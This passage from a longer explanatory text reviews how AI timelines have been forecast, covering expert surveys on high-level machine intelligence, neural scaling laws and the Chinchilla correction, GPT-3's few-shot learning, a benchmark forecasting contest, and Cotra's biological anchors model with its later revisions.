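Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. They could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys, and these people got the same HLMI definition and question format both times. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, and the chance they gave it of arriving by 2040 fell from 15% to 8%.

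This is weak evidence that researchers became more doubtful between 2016 and 2019. The change is not statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from the 22 people who gave probabilities. Their median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The 27 who gave years showed no such shift. Their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from 2063 to 2059.

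The new sample in 2019 gave a date two years later than the 2016 respondents' date, by the same method, even though its definition was easier to meet. Either researchers had become more pessimistic, or they paid little attention to the details of the definition. The large framing effects make the second explanation plausible.

Expectations about nearer events also seem to have had little influence on the HLMI date. The 2019 sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a person's dates for these milestones and their date for HLMI.

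### Who replied, and what they knew

Critics of the surveys often note that about four in five of the people contacted never replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that such rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% is typical for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This argument is a stronger defense of the 2023 survey, which was sent to that many people and had a 15% response rate, than of the earlier surveys, which were sent to far fewer.

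A low response rate distorts the result only if people who reply have different forecasts from people who don't. Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitations vague about the topic. In 2016 they also compared respondents with a sample of people who had not replied, and found that respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's HLMI date, so these differences probably had little effect on the result. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than others, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

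Another worry is that people drop out when they dislike the questions. Grace replies that 95% of respondents in 2023 reached the end. But only 73% finished in 2022, and in 2019 an even larger share, 214 people, skipped the forecasts. The surveys behind the forty-year figure are therefore more open to this objection than the 2023 survey Grace defends.

Some critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take part in the surveys. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. On timing, only 8% of the 2016 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. But a third had thought about it only "a little" or "very little", which strengthens the objection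 that the respondents were experts in building AI with no particular skill at forecasting it.

Grace largely accepts that objection. She concedes that the answers are inconsistent across question formats, and that individuals disagree so much that most of them must be far from the truth. But she argues that governments have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. An average can also be more accurate than the individual forecasts in it when people err in different directions and their errors cancel. Averaging doesn't correct an error that most respondents share, such as one produced by a question format that pushes nearly everyone toward later dates.

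### How firm the forty years were

Three surveys over six years put the date near 2060, and Walsh found a similar date among people outside machine learning. But the surveys shared most of their method and drew on similar people, so their agreement is weak evidence that the date was right.

The forty-year answer also obscured wide disagreement. In 2016, researchers who had studied in North America put the 50% date 74 years away, while those who had studied in Asia put it 30 years away. Forecasts hardly varied with experience or citations, so there was no obvious group of better-informed researchers to follow. The narrow bands around the published curves show how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely respondents agreed. In Adamczewski's pooled 2023 data, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of anywhere from 1% to 60%.

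Even the average respondent never ruled out an early arrival. The original method gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 in the 2016 survey and by 2029 in the 2022 survey. Those dates depend heavily on the optimistic minority, but Zhang and colleagues' method, which gives extreme answers less influence, still produced an 18% chance by 2040 and a 34% chance by 2050 in 2019. Reading "forty years" to mean that HLMI would not come before 2050 therefore ignored a chance that the researchers put at about one in three.

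## Scaling laws and the surprise of 2020 to 2022

Hans Moravec and other early forecasters could extrapolate the price of computing, but they couldn't show that more computing would make a machine more intelligent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues provided part of that evidence in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They showed that language models improve so regularly with model size, data and compute that a short formula predicts the improvement.

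### An 11% lower loss for ten times the compute

A language model predicts how a text continues by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's loss measures how poor these predictions are. For one token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−3, or about 5%.

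Kaplan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. As long as a model had enough data and a suitable size for its budget, its loss *L* followed a power law in the training compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *C*₀ is a constant that depends partly on how the text divides into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, cutting it by about 11%. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 5% to 7%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, so a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

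These are steeply diminishing returns, but they were strikingly regular, and some of the trends continued over more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's design hardly mattered compared with its scale. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A developer could therefore fit the curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

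Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss curve had to flatten before reaching zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their formulas also contradicted each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, where the loss predicted from compute fell below what the amount of training data would allow. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but warned that their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

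### The Chinchilla correction

Training takes about six operations for each parameter on each token, so the compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, so that with ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

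*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice looks odd at first because, in the same paper, the loss falls faster with more data (an exponent of 0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). The advice came from a separate formula for how the loss falls during training. In that formula, the part of the loss caused by too few training steps shrank with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for model size, so a little extra training seemed enough and the rest of the budget could go to parameters. Developers followed the advice with GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, which had between 175 and 280 billion parameters and were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

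Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that the large language models of the time were much too big for their compute budgets. They found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each.

The difference came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled training. Training normally begins with large adjustments to the parameters and ends with small ones, and a model does best if the adjustments shrink over the length of its own run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so their figures for short training came from the middle of long runs, before the small final adjustments, and were worse than short runs with their own schedules would have produced. Many of their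 models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly with compute at larger scales.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that separates the sources of loss:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first term estimates how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can go below it. The second is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. To test their conclusion, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

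| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

About five times as much of Gopher's loss came from having too little training text as from having too few parameters, so making it larger would have achieved little. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and better at almost everything. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. But this was the only comparison at large scale, because such models cost so much to train.

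The constants in the formula are less certain than they look. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit put the exponent for the growth of model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a suspiciously narrow range that doesn't overlap with the range from one of their other methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and challenged these confidence intervals. The advice to increase model size and training text in equal proportion is better supported, since the two methods that didn't use this formula gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49.

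The correction also changes what the 11% means. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.69, but the total falls by only about 4% because most of the loss at Chinchilla's scale is the floor. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful number, and that reducing it even slightly could bring a significant gain in ability.

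Newer work still finds diminishing returns to scaling pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by a few percent. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law, so no accepted theory predicts how far the trend will continue.

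### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the model as a test of whether performance would keep improving with scale. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that it would, and the team used the scaling laws to plan GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The loss stayed close to the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute.

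More surprisingly, GPT-3 could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot learning. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to retrain a language model on thousands of examples for each new task.

In one test, GPT-3 had to restore words that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between the letters. It restored 8% of them with only an instruction, 45% with one example, and 67% with many examples. GPT-3 probably hadn't seen this artificial task in training, so it seems to have learned it from the prompt. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples.

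GPT-3 could also do some arithmetic, although it was trained only to predict text. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so memorized answers can't explain the score. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

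### Why this mattered for timelines

Before 2020, most people could reasonably assume that AGI would require an unexpected idea. GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2 and differed mainly in the amount of computing and text used to train it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from scaling. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

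If general skill comes from scale, the date of AGI depends mainly on how fast developers can buy chips and build data centers, which forecasters can estimate from budgets and past trends. Epoch AI has found that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months. Forecasters who also estimate how much compute AGI requires can then calculate a date for it. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 and in 2022 moved the date earlier.

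The argument can also support long timelines. Each equal step down in loss takes many times more compute than the one before, so if AGI needs a much lower loss, developers could run short of money, chips, power or text before they reach it. The scaling laws mainly gave forecasters a reason to expect rapid progress while spending was growing quickly.

Most researchers don't seem to have changed their forecasts in response, at least at first. Respondents to the 2022 survey still gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2059 or 2060, almost the same date as before GPT-3.

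### From lower loss to useful skill

The scaling laws predict loss, but people who care about AGI want to know what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues said that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They compared falling loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies will produce it.

Brown and colleagues provided the first large body of evidence on whether models with lower loss are also more skilled. Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. These results support the link for the kinds of task that researchers already had tests for, mostly short questions with a known answer, but they don't show that the same models would learn to run a project for a month.

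Individual skills were also much less predictable than the average. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of the harder ones. On a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, every smaller version scored about as well as random guessing, while the full GPT-3 did somewhat better. The smaller models' scores gave little reason to expect that improvement.

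A skill can appear suddenly even if the underlying improvement is gradual. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 80%, the model completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers would show scores near zero for a long time and then a rapid rise.

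Scaling laws are hard to turn into AGI timelines because nobody knows what loss corresponds to AGI, or whether any loss does. A forecaster can use them to estimate how well the next model will predict text, but needs a separate argument to say whether it could do the work of a surgeon or a software engineer.

### The critics and their examples

In 2020, some researchers thought scaling had already stopped yielding much improvement. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points, to 68%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

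Within months, GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA, and 86% with examples in the prompt. Much of LAMBADA turned out to be in its training data, but its score was nearly the same on the passages that were not. Scale explains only part of the jump. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so a model may choose a word that would continue it. With examples, even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. The slow progress that Bisk and colleagues saw was therefore due at least partly to a flaw in how researchers presented the task.

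Their broader argument was that a system can't learn what language means from text alone, without experience of the world the text describes. A better LAMBADA score doesn't refute this, but it shows that a plateau on one benchmark is weak evidence for a limit on the whole method.

Models also improved on other weaknesses within two years. GPT-3 got 47% on reading questions from high-school English exams, while Chinchilla got 82%, though the two teams worded their prompts differently. Earlier work on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, had suggested that imitating text better would not make models more truthful. Chinchilla got 44% on it without examples in the prompt, against 30% for Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gain to better modeling of the training text.

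Some failures had little to do with intelligence. GPT-3 could almost never spell a word backwards, even after many examples, because it received text as tokens, most of them several letters long, rather than as individual letters.

In early 2022, mathematics and formal reasoning looked like the critics' best remaining examples. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The largest surprise of the period came a few months later, in mathematics.

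### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, a group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict AI progress. Around seventy people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probabilities for a range of scores as well as a central estimate. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

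| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognize actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognize pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance. If the ranges had been sound and the four results independent, two or more misses would have had about a one in twenty chance. The results were probably not independent, since MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than forecast, so the forecasters hadn't underestimated progress on all four benchmarks.

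The best score on the MATH benchmark in 2021 was 6.9%. Steinhardt found the forecasts surprisingly bold, especially the prediction of 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in 2022, almost reaching the 2025 forecast. In a talk that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt described progress as much faster than predicted.

The miss in 2022 was so large partly because of luck. Google published Minerva's score on June 30, the day the first forecasts closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic for 2022. They would still have been badly wrong about 2023, for which they had predicted 21%.

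The forecasters had other excuses. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. For MATH, he was about 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which forecast without the software limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

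Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. When the group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were far too hard for models at the time. This evidence is only anecdotal, since hardly any researchers had recorded a prediction.

The contest is less clear evidence for scaling. Chinchilla, which set the MMLU record, used no more compute than Gopher but divided it better between model size and training text. Minerva had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Both results depended on better methods as well as large models. But the methods were fairly simple and researchers found them within a year, so they look more like the steady work that Armstrong and Sotala described than a rare insight.

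The next year's results fit the scaling account better. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt reports that the records had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. The MMLU score came from OpenAI's GPT-4 without special training for the exam, and Steinhardt credits the score mainly to scale. The MATH record came from GPT-4 with further training on worked solutions.

Steinhardt had made new forecasts in July 2022, and both results fell near the middle of his forecasts. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. A month before their forecasts closed, their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt had already called that too low, because simply combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla should give about 74%.

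A surprise on two exams provides little direct evidence about when AI will be able to do most jobs. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had found weak evidence that forecasters instead expected more progress than occurred. A modest revision toward earlier dates therefore seems about right.

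## Forecasting from computing power: the biological anchors model and its revision

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer would be as fast as a brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a model that does a brain's work. Training such a model takes far more computing than running it. She posted her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, that September as a *Draft report on AI timelines*. She asked readers not to share its charts widely because many of the numbers were still changing, but people still shared the main result, a median for transformative AI near 2050.

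Cotra asked when developers could afford the computing power to train a "transformative model", a single model that would count as transformative AI when running in many copies. This is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. The scaling laws made it plausible that a large enough training run would produce such a model. The forecast then needs estimates of how much computing power the training takes and how fast developers are approaching that amount.

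### How fast a brain computes

The first estimate, based on the brain, comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He relies most on a method that counts the signals crossing the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross them every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

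Another method starts with a part of the brain, such as the retina, whose job artificial systems can already roughly do, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit on its computing power. The last, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at less than 10%. He described these estimates as back-of-the-envelope calculations in an area where neuroscientists have no consensus.

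If the 10^15 estimate is right, hardware fast enough to run a brain-like program was already cheap in 2020. A single Nvidia V100 chip performed about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost around $10,000. But nobody had such a program, and developers create one through training. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

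### Six guesses at the cost of training

Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra estimated the amount using six comparisons with nature, or "anchors". Epoch AI's explanation gives the median and weight for each. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six are much too low.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
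|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor treats the computation a human brain performs while growing up as a training run. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 in total. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a very low figure would imply that some systems of the time, such as DeepMind's game-playing AlphaStar, already had a good chance of being transformative.

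The evolution anchor counts all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, with brains on average no more powerful than a nematode worm's. If neurons have existed for 600 million years, the median estimate of 10^41 FLOP works out to about 5,000 operations per second for each creature. This is an inefficient way to design a mind, because people don't have to search blindly as evolution does.

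The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They assume a model that does about as much computing as the brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. The hard part is estimating the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be a second for a model learning to predict the next word, but months for one learning to run a research program.

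Suppose, using round numbers close to Cotra's, that a model performs 10^16 operations per second of experience and needs 2 × 10^13 examples. Training takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and about 6 × 10^33 if each lasts nine hours. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones to about 12 days, and her long ones to 32 years. She named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

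The genome anchor also assumes a model that uses as much computing power as a brain, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Training such a model would resemble evolution, with long waits before each result, so Cotra considered only long horizons for it.

### What developers could afford

Cotra then estimated how much computing developers could buy. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which by her figures would happen in the early 2040s. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years before leveling off. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

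The spending forecast was high for its time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares it with forecasts made in a 2022 contest by superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of the mid-2020s to cost about $35 million and spending to double only every 8.4 years.

Cotra's forecast of the computing used in the largest training run of 2025 was very good. She expected developers to spend $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. This was partly luck, because she later decided that her price estimate had been nearly ten times too pessimistic. At the corrected price, $1 billion would have bought much more computing than any known run used, so developers seem to have spent less than she expected.

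For each year, the model calculates the chance that developers can afford the required computing. The combined distribution reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI by very early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then.

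### Closing a gap of 11.5 factors of ten

A simplified example shows why the result depends mostly on the growth rate. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is near the middle of Cotra's distribution. GPT-3, the largest run when she finished the report, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers would therefore have to gain a factor of about 3 × 10^11, or 11.5 factors of ten.

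They can do this by buying more computing or by finding algorithms that need less of it. Forecasters combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Factors of ten per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
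|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 0.29 | 40 | 2060 |
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions after 2025) | 0.39 | 29 | 2049 |
| 10.7-fold (recent figures from Epoch AI) | 1.03 | 11 | 2031 |
| 14-fold | 1.15 | 10 | 2030 |

The same training requirement is forty years away at Cotra's growth rate and ten years away at Epoch AI's. An error in the requirement changes the date less than this difference in rates does. If training needs a thousand times more computing power than assumed, the date is about eight years later at Cotra's rate and three years later at Epoch AI's.

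The growth rate in Cotra's forecast varied, with a jump in spending before 2025. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts the total increase she allowed for between 2020 and 2050 at about 13 factors of ten, with 6 from spending and 3.5 each from prices and algorithms. Because this total includes the jump, it averages 0.43 factors of ten a year, slightly more than in the table.

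### The growth rate Cotra underestimated

The 10.7-fold figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, looked for the mistake that made Cotra's median so late. He used a review by John Crox, who had compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections for the next few years. On those figures, training compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with the same gain from algorithms, that gives 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, slightly faster than the last row of the table.

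Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by only about 30% a year. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like AlexNet's but cannot test methods on a transformative model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

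That reasoning was sensible, but later work found that measured progress can differ about tenfold between tasks, and is slowest on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any of the other three main parts. Using Hernandez and Brown's figure unadjusted would have moved the date in the illustration only from 2049 to 2043, so most of the error came from the evidence she had.

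Alexander probably attributes too much of the error to algorithms. Cotra was about right on training compute up to 2025, but she expected it to grow only 1.9-fold a year afterward, about half the rate in the figures Alexander uses. In the illustration, correcting only the assumption about algorithms shortens the wait from 29 years to 15, while correcting only the one about compute shortens it to 17. Alexander also says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which is higher than her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply.

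In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a later version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. When Crox applied the new growth rates to this version, the model's median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. A forecaster could therefore accept nearly all of Cotra's reasoning and still expect transformative AI twenty years earlier. The result does not show that 2030 is right, because the estimate of the required computing remains as uncertain as it was in 2020.

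The original report gave only about an 8% chance of that by 2030. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research pointed out that one reason was Cotra's use of single numbers for the trends in prices and algorithms, which ignored their uncertainty. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn changed the inputs and found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period.

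### From 2050 to 2040 and beyond

Cotra had already shortened her own timeline by then. In August 2022, Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave these new dates for transformative AI:

| Chance of having arrived | View in 2020 | View in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

The first reason she listed was that she had lowered the bar for what a model must be able to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times faster would shorten that to one year.

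This partly changes the question, because automating one field is easier than automating all of them. But it also brings the original, harder milestone closer, provided that AI researchers speed up progress that much. One commenter doubted this, because experiments on large models are limited by computing power as well as by people.

The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need the ability to learn difficult new skills quickly. She thought that training this ability would take very long examples, and she had seen little evidence that it could be done with much less compute. But an AI that writes code for AI research could do without this ability, since its tasks give quick feedback and there is plenty of code to learn from. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a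 brain, with a horizon of about one second.

Her other reasons relied more on events. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, though it might have stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted, as in Steinhardt's contest. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research investment than her trend lines allowed for. The correction to the price of computing amounted to nearly a factor of ten, or about two and a half years at the growth rate she had assumed.

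Cotra counted Chinchilla as a reason for a later date. Her 2020 model relied on Kaplan and colleagues' older advice about data, so after the correction, training a brain-sized model would take more computing power than she had thought. Commenters replied that a better training recipe can't make AI harder to build, since developers could still use the old one. They seem to be right, because AGI presumably requires a certain level of performance rather than a certain network size, and Chinchilla's recipe reaches a given level of performance with less computing power.

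The new numbers were rough. They added 15 percentage points of probability in the four years after 2036 but only 10 in the ten years after 2040, and several readers found such a sharp drop hard to justify. Cotra agreed that she might smooth it out on reflection, but she expected progress to slow once spending could no longer grow so quickly. She also described pressures for and against a large revision. It would make her earlier judgment look bad, but most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

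She has continued to revise her forecasts. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year a leading AI company could lose all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance of AI that beats the world's best expert in any field. She soon found her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on the same blog, she still thought full automation of AI research was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out for that year.

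In November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extrapolating the latest acceleration would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This is a conditional calculation, not her median forecast, and her probabilities for 2026 concern different milestones from the one she had dated to 2040. Still, Cotra, who in 2022 gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, now takes seriously the possibility that it could arrive well before then.

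### A forecast that ignores how AI works

In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* (2021), also for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. His approach did not use evidence about brains, chips or benchmarks.

Laplace's rule of succession is the classic answer to problems of this kind. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, 64 failures by the end of 2020 give a 1.5% chance for 2021 and about 20% for the years up to 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, which is far too high for AGI in the first year of research.

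Davidson replaced that starting point with about 1 in 300, based on how often researchers have achieved other ambitious goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures or developing technologies that transform society. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year becomes 1/(300 + *n*). The chance by 2036 then falls to about 4%:

1 − 363/379 ≈ 0.042

Counting each year as one attempt gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, though far more people worked on AI in 2020 and had far more computing power. Davidson also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computing power. Both were growing fast, so either method raises the probability of AGI in the near future. His central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 15% and about 78% at the time.

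The method is a useful check on the claim that only enthusiasm for current AI could lead someone to take an early date seriously. Even someone who knew nothing about neural networks should have given AGI a several percent chance of arriving within sixteen years. But the method is a poor guide to the actual date, because the result depends heavily on the choice of 1 in 300 and GPT-3 counts only as one more failure. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now uses evidence that the method excludes. He made a "strong update" toward shorter timelines after the evaluation group METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

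### Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known criticism of Cotra's report came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a 2021 essay that called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He argued that the computing a task needs depends on the algorithm. The brain uses one algorithm, evolution used another, and AGI will probably use a third that nobody knows yet, so the number of operations in a brain is almost no guide to how many AGI will need. The AlexNet study illustrates this, since the same skill at recognizing pictures took 44 times less computing after seven years, while the human visual system had not changed.

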